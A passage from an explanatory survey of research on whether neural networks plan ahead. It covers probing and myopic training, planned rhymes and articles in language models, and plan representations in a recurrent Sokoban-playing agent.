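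They also tested whether the model retains information about routes it doesn't take. Each map had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no points with them. On short paths, the processing of the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths, with four points between start and goal, the ratio was 1.45, and accuracy fell from 92 to 60 percent. Models trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.29 on short paths and 1.82 on longer ones. The models therefore kept some information about the unused correct path, but this doesn't show that they compared the two solutions, because tracing connections back from the goal would also pick up both. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within each experiment.

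Training a network on a task that requires looking ahead doesn't guarantee that it will learn to look ahead. Hu and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on maps in which several arms lead out from the starting point and only one reaches the goal. The transformers picked an arm at random, so with five arms they were right at most a fifth of the time. They failed because the training data always included the correct path up to the current point, which let them predict every step after the first by following the only connection that led onwards. This shortcut left only the first step to learn, and Hu and colleagues prove that learning it alone can be as hard as a problem on which standard training methods are known to struggle. A model solved the task when they also trained it to predict backwards from later parts of the path.

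### Why a readable future is not a plan

Suppose a program prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on by adding two to the last number. When its state is 4, a probe can predict the number three steps later with perfect accuracy by adding six. But the probe does that arithmetic, and the program doesn't represent 10 until it gets there. An intervention wouldn't necessarily show that the program has no plan, since changing the state from 4 to 14 would change every later number, as it would if the program had planned them. To test for a plan, a researcher would have to change a representation of the later number while leaving the present one alone, and this program has no such representation. Experiments on planned rhymes in language models attempt this kind of intervention.

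A probe can also read information that the network never uses. At the railway crossing, the state might contain the time of day because that helps predict trains, and a probe could use the time to predict whether the station café will be open in an hour.

Besides training a second probe on the raw input, an experimenter can restrict probes to linear maps, which limits what they can compute for themselves, and choose a target that no linear map could get from the input. An experimenter can also compare cases in which the next-token prediction is the same but the later future differs, as in the three rows of the table above. If a probe can tell these cases apart, it is using information beyond the next-token prediction.

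### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Information that later steps use may have got into an earlier hidden state in either of two ways. In pre-caching, the network computes something now that only later steps need, as when the recurrent network keeps the first letter of "a - a" while predicting the dash. With breadcrumbs, the network computes what it needs for the current prediction, and later steps benefit as well. For example, a model reading a French novel needs to recognize that the text is in French to predict the next word, and the same information helps it predict the words after that.

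Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, introduced these terms and a training method to separate the two. In ordinary training, an error at position 9 also adjusts how the network computes its hidden states at positions 1 to 8. Written out, the training signal is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and ∇θᵢ is the adjustment to the weights as used at position i. Myopic training keeps only the terms where j = i. Later positions can still read the earlier hidden states, but their errors no longer influence what those states contain. Anything useful there is a breadcrumb, and the extra loss compared with ordinary training, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

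The first experiment used a task designed to reward pre-caching. At each position, the network receives a random number x and a switch. The correct output is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. The current output never depends on the sine for the current number, but if the network computes that sine immediately, it only has to add up ten stored values later. A linear probe can't compute sin(10x) from x, because the correlation between them is almost exactly zero.

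With ordinary training, the probe found the sine after the first layer, and the loss was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the switch was on. With myopic training, the loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, little or no better than the 1.26 a network would get by always answering zero. The ordinary network pre-cached even when the switch was on only 1 percent of the time, although about 90 percent of the values it stored would never be useful.

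Multiplication gave a similar result. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the network with ordinary training reached 99 percent accuracy and the one with myopic training reached 26 percent, though both were perfect when the first number had three digits or fewer. When the researchers added extra zeros to the input in a separate test, the ordinary network improved, apparently because it used those positions for intermediate work, but the myopic network got worse.

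In ordinary English, the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 and got a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use any earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context. At this size, breadcrumbs explain most of what one position contributes to the next.

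They also continued training Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. The gap grew with size from 70 million weights upwards. This suggests that larger models pre-cache more, but the evidence is limited because the models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, the texts were only 64 tokens long, and the largest model has less than a hundredth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B.

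Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a much larger gap, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training, so model size can't be the only factor. Part of the difference may come from the method. Rofin and colleagues also prevented later errors from adjusting the weights that prepare earlier positions for attention, which Wu and colleagues allowed. Probes for parts of speech and simple grammar worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so the myopic models weren't lacking basic syntax.

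Rofin and colleagues identify a third source of information about the future, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a computation is useful at some positions, the network may also carry it out at others where it isn't. They studied this in a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game played with discs. At any moment, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, but probes could still read their contents better than chance. Rofin and colleagues traced the contribution of each part of the training signal and found that the signal from the immediate next move had no measurable effect on how the network represented these squares. Pre-caching contributed, and circuit sharing appeared to contribute more. A probe may therefore find information at one position because the same computation is useful at other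 positions.

Rofin and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, to test whether pre-caching explains why probes can read later tokens. They removed sparse features one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the next prediction and later ones. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from a single hidden state. The features that mattered most for later predictions, relative to the next one, tended to contribute less to these maps. The researchers take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, since the maps relied mainly on features that the model was already using to predict the next token.

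The result is less surprising given that a pre-cached feature can prepare for a later step without forecasting the next few tokens. In the sine task, the network stores a number that it will later add to others, and that number alone predicts the eventual output poorly. Many of Gemma's most pre-cached features relate to code and other formal text, where a model might need to keep track of an open bracket long before it can predict what will come just before the closing one. A probe that tests only for upcoming tokens could therefore miss much of a network's preparation and detect forecasts that the network never uses.

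## Planned words in language models

A probe may be able to read a later word from a language model's hidden state even if the model didn't plan that word. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a word as planned only if the model's representation of it causes the model to write it (forward planning) and also shapes the words before it (backward planning).

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning. A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas". If deleting that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, the model was using forward planning. It was using backward planning only if the representation also helped it produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would be a good guess whatever the capital was called.

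Some forecasts that probes can read from hidden states fail even the test for forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment in which Dong and colleagues predicted a story's animal from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Their probes also worked well on some models. They then copied the hidden state at that position, in every layer, into a run that had produced a different animal. The new animal appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and the original usually stayed. The model may have worked out the animal later from the rest of the prompt, which it could still read through attention. The wording of the stories also gave little sign that the model had prepared for the animal. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals.

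### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming couplets are a better test, because the second line has to end on a particular sound and still make sense. A model could write most of the line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that ends with it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out what led the model to write "rabbit", they approximated part of its computation with 30 million sparse features and traced which of them contributed to the word.

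Features for the candidate rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected to find that the model improvised.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". They also suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, one token at a time. This affected the last word only at the line break.

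To test whether the model worked backward from the planned word "rabbit", the researchers traced what led it to write "like" in the original line. The "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the comparison disappeared and the model wrote words that suited "habit" instead.

Researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. Some of the new lines led naturally to that word. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" gave a line about the path of a lone white rabbit. But in a poem about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" gave "who tried to be helpful and green", where the last word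 doesn't follow from the rest of the line. The 70 percent figure counts only endings, so it measures forward planning, in which the model chooses the last word in advance. The evidence for backward planning, in which the model writes the line to lead up to that word, comes from individual examples.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan. They also describe their published cases as a biased sample, because their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on the same model, so later studies used models with public weights.

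### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first tested planning one word ahead, which is about the shortest plan possible. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it has to work out the noun before it writes the article.

The dataset contained 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 required "an". Each prompt began with a completed example, such as one ending in "a biologist", to show the model what form of answer to give. Every model wrote "a" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. When "an" was required, the two smallest models still always wrote "a", the models with 4 and 8 billion weights did better, and the one with 14 billion was right more than 80 percent of the time.

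In the largest model's circuit, features for "accountant" become active at the word "is". These activate other features that raise the score of the token "an". After writing "an", the model writes "accountant".

To test this explanation, the researchers set the features for the planned noun to zero in cases that a model had got right. The probability of the correct article fell when that article was "an" and hardly changed when it was "a". This makes sense because "a" is much more common, so a model without information about the noun would still write it. In cases that a model had got wrong, the researchers multiplied the same features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not have this effect.

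The fivefold increase also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so these models have the connection from noun to article even though they often fail to use it. When they wrongly chose "a", far fewer features for the noun were active than when they correctly chose "an".

Most of the "accountant" feature's influence on "an" must pass through other features, such as those for the article, because the interventions had much weaker effects when the researchers repeated them with all other features held at their original values. Only the direct link between the feature and "an" could act in this test, and boosting the noun did harm as often as good. The test addressed a simpler explanation, that the feature raises the score of "an" directly because the two directions happen to be similar in the hidden state. Combined with a general tendency to write some article at that point, this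 would produce "an" without any step that selects the article.

The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case writing "an" would just be starting the word. To address this, Hanna and Ameisen used subtraction problems such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1", a phrase much less likely to be a single unit. Models with 8 billion weights or more always chose the right verb. The smallest models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb. They mostly wrote "are", producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

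In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a larger model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They asked it how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and the answer began "Now there". When they steered the hidden state at the question mark towards the answer 1, the model wrote "is" 93 percent of the time and "1" 58 percent of the time. When they instead put "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so steering must have changed the number directly, not only by changing the verb. However, this was one of the strongest cases, and across all the test questions steering rarely changed the number.

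The ability doesn't extend to every similar task. In Spanish, where a noun's gender determines whether "el" or "la" comes before it, the Qwen-3 models had few features for the planned noun, and changing them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan separately for each kind of case, starting with the ones common in training.

### Couplets in open models

Writing a couplet requires planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the largest model completed about 60 percent of them with a perfect rhyme.

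The circuits found in the larger models mostly looked like improvisation. The model begins the second line with little reference to the rhyme. Near the end of the line, features that mark this position become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Attention then brings the rhyming sound forward, and the model uses it to predict a word that fits.

The researchers next tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its sound by −3 and added features for a different sound at seven times their usual strength. In the models with 8 and 14 billion weights, about 40 percent of the second lines then rhymed with the new sound, which counts as forward planning under the first condition.

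The test for backward planning compared the original second line with the one written under steering, each with its last word removed. The model completed both while being steered towards the new rhyme. If the rewritten line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often from that line, but it produced the rhyme equally often from both. This was despite steering having changed the words in the middle of the line, and in the larger models having changed them more than ordinary random sampling does.

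The models showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before a short phrase that led up to it, such as "in the night". When the researchers activated features like this during simple children's stories, the largest model sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word. Only about 10 percent of its outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding text to fit the word.

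Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen-3 models, and steered them with a simpler method:

s = 1.5 × (x̄_new − x̄_old)

Here x̄_old is the average hidden state at a chosen position in lines with the original rhyme, and x̄_new is the average in lines with the new rhyme. Adding s to the hidden state at the end of the first line changed the rhyme. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed.

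To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick", so the prompt was only "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model chooses a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance would predict, the words of the second line must be leading towards that sound. All 23 models passed. Lines written under steering led towards the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines led towards their own.

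Both studies used Qwen-3, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The tests also differ in sensitivity. When the first line is removed, only the second line can suggest the rhyme, so the test can detect even slight preparation. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while the model completed both versions, which may have hidden a small advantage for the rewritten line. Both results are consistent with these models preparing only weakly for a rhyme.

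These models also seem to plan less specifically than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and may select a rhyme sound early and the word itself later. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two of them between "night" and "light", which rhyme. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between different rhymes.

### Where the rhyme is stored

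In Claude 3.5 Haiku, interventions worked at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether they also work there in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. These probes did far better than similar probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. The information was most clearly concentrated at the line break in the largest model of each family.

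They then used patching to test whether the models rely on this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. They copied the hidden state at a single token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results of copying the state in every layer of some of the larger models, averaged over five such pairs.

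| Model | New rhyme after copying the last word's state | New rhyme after copying the line break's state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the line break had a substantial effect. When Ma and Rui changed one layer at a time, the last word influenced the rhyme in the early layers, but its influence dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62, as that of the line break rose. The line break's influence peaked at layer 33, where patching produced the new rhyme 63 percent of the time. Most of the information from the last word reached the line break through five attention heads, which each perform one of attention's many parallel comparisons. Changing the output of these heads produced the new rhyme 57 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the peak effect.

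Five pairs of prompts is a small sample, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the peak, 48 to 78 percent, is still far above the other models. Maar and colleagues found a second exception in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Steering at the line break also works in that model. They also found that Gemma 3 27B doesn't depend on the line break alone. It could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme when they blocked attention to either the line break or the last word, but not when they blocked both.

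The position of an intervention affects whether its result is evidence of planning. The hidden state at "fright" has to represent that word, including its sound. If a researcher replaces it with the state for "fear", even a model that improvises will rhyme with "fear", because it attends to that position when it needs a rhyme. Replacing the last word's state is therefore much like changing the prompt. The line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from earlier text. That information could still be a copy of the earlier word's sound rather than a choice of the next rhyming word. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are stronger evidence of planning, because "rabbit" doesn't appear in the first line.

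A study of two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, shows how easily the position of an intervention's effect can be misinterpreted. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) suppressed the features for one rhyme and injected a feature for another at each token in turn of a poem that lacked only its ending. In one example, the probability of "around" stayed near zero until the injection reached the final token, when the probability rose to 46 percent. The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the Claude result. Jacopin corrected this in a July 2026 revision because the intervention worked at the end of the prompt but not at the line break. An effect at the final token shows how the model chooses its next word, which doesn't require a plan.

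### Telling planning from improvising

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) classify individual cases as planning or improvisation. They find a sparse feature that promotes a token the model will write later, and suppress it at an earlier position. They call the case planning if suppression changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the later one, and removes the later token from the output. They call it improvisation if suppression matters only just before the later token. They leave the case unclassified if the later token already appears in the prompt or if suppression turns the output into nonsense.

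They applied these criteria to Gemma 2 2B. Given the line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. By these criteria, Gemma improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku planned one.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of school subjects by their marks, which are the second item in each entry. Python counts from zero, so the program has to refer to item 1. A feature for "1" was already active just before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer worked. Of 60 tasks that the instruction-trained model could solve, the procedure identified planning in 13 and improvising in 11, and was inconclusive for the other 36.

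The disappearance of the "1" adds little to the evidence from the changed comma, because the model has no place to write a "1" once it has closed the bracket. Injecting a different target would be a stronger test. If a feature for "0" made the model write a working program that sorted by subject name, the text before the number would have changed to suit the new target.

Nainani and colleagues also found that planning can go wrong. The base model, which had only been pretrained, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one task it failed, the correct formula was n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The model had features for the "2" it needed, but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features gave the right answer. The base model could already plan in this case, and instruction training may have helped mainly by making it choose the better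 plan.

### Why some models plan and others don't

Model size explains part of the variation. Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models were better at choosing "an" and "is", and easier to steer towards a new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because a model has to identify a later word and learn how to prepare for it in each kind of text. Training may therefore produce it only after simpler improvements have run out.

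Model size can't be the whole explanation, because steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B, while patching there does almost nothing in Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly eight times as many weights. Something in the design or training of these model families must also matter, but nobody has identified it. All of these models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so the experiments don't show how far ahead current systems plan.

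How much a model gains by planning depends on the task. English text constantly requires a choice between "a" and "an", and the noun that follows usually determines which is correct. A line of verse can lead to a rhyme in many ways, and a model can often find an acceptable one at the last moment. Training would therefore plausibly produce planning for articles and little of it for rhymes.

Hanna and Ameisen also discuss a possible cause in the training method, drawing on 2024 work by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan. If a pretraining text contains "an accountant" and the model predicts "a", it is penalized for that token. But its next input is still "an", so it can still predict "accountant" and never has to continue from its own mistake. The path-finding transformers of Hu and colleagues failed for a related reason.

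Supplying the correct text during training weakens the pressure to plan but doesn't remove it. The person who wrote the text knew which noun was coming, so a model that works out the noun will better predict the article before it. But the model doesn't face the further consequences of a bad choice, such as having to finish a sentence that no longer fits. Reinforcement learning adds those consequences, because the model continues from its own words and the reward depends on the result.

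The hypothesis predicts that models trained this way plan more, but the evidence so far is indirect. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-trained models generally scored higher than base models on their measures of planning for rhymes. In the Qwen-3 family, the instruction-trained models were better at choosing "is", but the base models were slightly better at choosing "an". Instruction training also changes much else about a model, including how much arithmetic it has been trained on. A direct test would train copies of the same model on the same tasks, some on correct text and some on their own output, and compare how strongly a planned word affects the words before it.

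## Plans in a recurrent game-playing agent

The best understood example of anticipation in a recurrent network is an agent that DeepMind researchers trained in 2019 to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets inside a small maze. The agent learned entirely from the consequences of its own moves, without a forward model or examples of good play. Other researchers have since found representations in its hidden state of pushes it makes up to 50 steps later, changed those representations, and traced much of the computation that produces them.

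### Why Sokoban needs foresight

The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box against a wall can only slide along that wall. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight-square area, so a box can also block the player's way to other boxes.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, gave the agent 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 points for finishing the level, and subtracted a small amount for every step. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point right away, but it can make the level unsolvable and lose the agent the 10 points, so the agent has to choose its first push based on pushes it may need to make 20 or 30 steps later. It also can't rely on remembered solutions, because it trained on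 900,000 levels and was tested on new ones.

### A hidden state shaped like the board

The agent's network is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates, which are multipliers that control what enters the hidden state and what stays there. In a ConvLSTM, the hidden state is a grid with one cell for each square of the board. Each layer of the DRC holds 32 numbers per square, which form 32 grids called channels. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using small tables of weights, called kernels, that are the same everywhere on the board.

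The version that most studies use has three layers and runs all three of them three times before each move. If f stands for one pass through the three layers, the update for move t is

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

where iₜ is an encoding of the current board and sₜ₋₁ is the hidden state left over from the previous move. The network therefore does nine layers of computation per move, and at the next move it can continue from wherever it had got to. Apart from a shortcut that gives each layer a summary of the whole board, information travels only one square per layer, so tracing a route across the board takes several passes.

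The network outputs a choice of move and an estimate of the total reward still to come. The training algorithm uses the estimate to determine whether a move turned out better than expected. The agent therefore learns to predict a single number for the whole position, but it is not trained to predict what the board will look like after a move.

### What extra computing time does

Guez and colleagues looked for three behavioural signs of planning: coping with new levels, learning from limited data, and doing better with more time to compute. After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99 percent of new levels, compared with 84 percent for an agent designed to simulate possible futures. Its performance fell by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four.

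To test the effect of extra computing time, researchers held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It saw nothing new, but its network kept running. The agent then solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler LSTM, without the grid layout, did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent and found a similar gain of 4.7 percent from six thinking steps. The agent could solve some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early. The extra computation therefore seems to prevent hasty pushes. A better rule of thumb for recognising dangerous positions could do the same, so behaviour alone can't show whether the network represents later moves.

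### Reading and rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues set three requirements for planning. The agent must form sequences of possible future actions, it must evaluate these plans by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

To look for plans, the researchers trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

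Probes given the network's hidden state did far better than comparison probes given only the board. Widening the input from one square to a block of nine helped the comparison probes a lot but made little difference to the hidden-state probes. The network had evidently gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored it at the relevant square. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

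The arrows also changed while the network was running. In one level, the agent's first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. After a few more passes, the plan had changed to a longer route that kept the corridor open. Bush and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. This is the weakest part of their argument, because it relies on individual examples and seeing that a plan changed doesn't show why it changed.

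The evidence that the plans influence behaviour is stronger. The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, in which the agent normally takes the short one. At each square on the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden state. They also added the vector for the first step of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. The table compares the results with those for random vectors of similar size.

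| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely from one set to the next, so the clearest contrast is in the last row. The researchers had put in the first step of the long route, so it is not surprising that the agent took it. But they had not put in the remaining steps, and in the examples they show, the probes then found those steps in the hidden state too, so the network had filled in a plan to follow the changed step.

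Those levels were simple and purpose-built, but Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise intervention on 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels. When they changed the represented push, the box moved accordingly 49 percent of the time. Some of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Changing the agent's own represented steps had success rates of 7 and 21 percent on the same two measures. The plan therefore seems to consist mainly of box movements, with the agent's steps chosen to fit them. The probe for boxes could identify at least 90 percent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

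### Pauses before moving

The plan improves as the network runs. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra passes, their probes became increasingly accurate at predicting its eventual moves.

The agent often takes extra time without anyone holding it still. It walks in a small loop and returns to the same square without touching a box, although every step costs reward. The loops could be a flaw that training failed to remove, but Taufeeque and colleagues found several signs that most of them serve to provide computing time:

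- Most loops start within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push can do the most damage.
- Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of these early loops.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with a wait of the same length, the agent went on to follow the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.
- During loops, the probe's score for predicting box pushes rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at matching moments outside loops.

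They also trained versions of the agent that were penalized less for waiting than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these agents waited, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or looping stayed roughly the same.

The agent therefore learned from reward alone to delay its first push until its plan was further along. The network can do this without representing how good its plan is, perhaps because no push becomes strong enough to be selected until a path has reached the box.

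### How the network builds a path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, shows that one can read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. In 20 of them, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box from that square in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. The other 37 mostly hold the next move or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

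Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a short-term channel holds the first push while a long-term channel holds the second. Once the first box has passed, the second push appears in a short-term channel as well.

To test whether the agent depends on these stored paths, the researchers erased what a channel had carried over from earlier and let the network recompute the channel's value from the board. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the gap, because doing the same to a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3 percent.

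The researchers also edited the channels directly to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Editing the channels that hold only the next move worked about 99 percent of the time, but this is only weak evidence of planning. Editing the box channels worked 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for the earlier probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for the probe. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

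The invented level below is a simplified example of how the channels produce a route. A is the agent, B a box, T the target and # a wall. On the second and third boards, > marks a square from which the agent plans to push the box right, and v marks a square from which it plans to push the box down.

```
 The level         Paths begin       Paths join

# # # # # # #     # # # # # # #     # # # # # # #
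# . . . . . #     # . . . . . #     # . . . . . #
# A B . . . #     # . > > . . #     # . > > > v #
# . # # # . #     # . # # # v #     # . # # # v #
# . # . . T #     # . # > > . #     # . # . . . #
# # # # # # #     # # # # # # #     # # # # # # #
```

The network's kernels that respond to the picture of the board activate path channels near the box and the target. Other kernels then extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Bush and colleagues had already noticed this two-way growth in their arrows. Kernels that extend a path straight ahead have larger weights than those that turn it, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it.

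On the second board, two paths lead back from the target. The one along the bottom row runs into a wall, so it cannot reach the box. Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the kernels that extend paths spread negative values as well as positive ones. The negative value spreads from the blocked end along the bottom path and erases that path. The other path continues upwards and meets the one coming from the box.

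Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation of pruning in 512 levels. They looked for moments when part of a path faded next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This kept the path from fading 85 percent of the time in the long-term channels but only 49 percent of the time in the short-term channels, perhaps because negative values there also serve other purposes.

One of those jobs is settling conflicts between routes. If two good routes leave a box in different directions, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other at the box's square, and only the one with the higher value stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so a plan for later can stay active alongside a conflicting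 plan for now.

The network then copies the box's route into the channels for the agent's steps, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Other channels pick out the step at the agent's current position, which becomes its move. When the new board arrives, kernels that respond to the new positions of the agent and boxes erase the step the agent has just made. This keeps the plan up to date, but the erasing depends only on where things are now, so it is not evidence that the network checks its predictions.

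The researchers also found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four other copies of the agent, which they had trained separately.

### Solving larger boards by changing the weights

This account also explains why the agent fails on some larger boards. It trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. On larger boards, the values in the path channels fade as a path gets longer, so the two ends may never meet. The network could solve a long zigzag level up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger. It solved a level with a tempting dead end at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30.

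If fading is the cause, strengthening the kernels that maintain and update the hidden state should help. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.2 without retraining, and the network then solved the zigzag level up to 25 by 25 and the dead-end level at 40 by 40. (The paper's main text gives the factor for the largest board as 1.4, but the appendix describing the experiment gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.) Because the network's final layers fit only one board size, the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads the next move from the hidden state.

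The test covered only a few specially designed levels, and the paths fade again on even larger boards. But changing the weights fixed the failure identified in the account, which supports the account more strongly than showing that it matches what the network does on ordinary levels.

### Spreading a path or simulating a push

A sceptic could say that this network only spreads numbers through a maze. A simple program can find a route without simulating anyone's movement, by marking the squares next to the exit, then the squares next to those, and so on until the marks reach the start.

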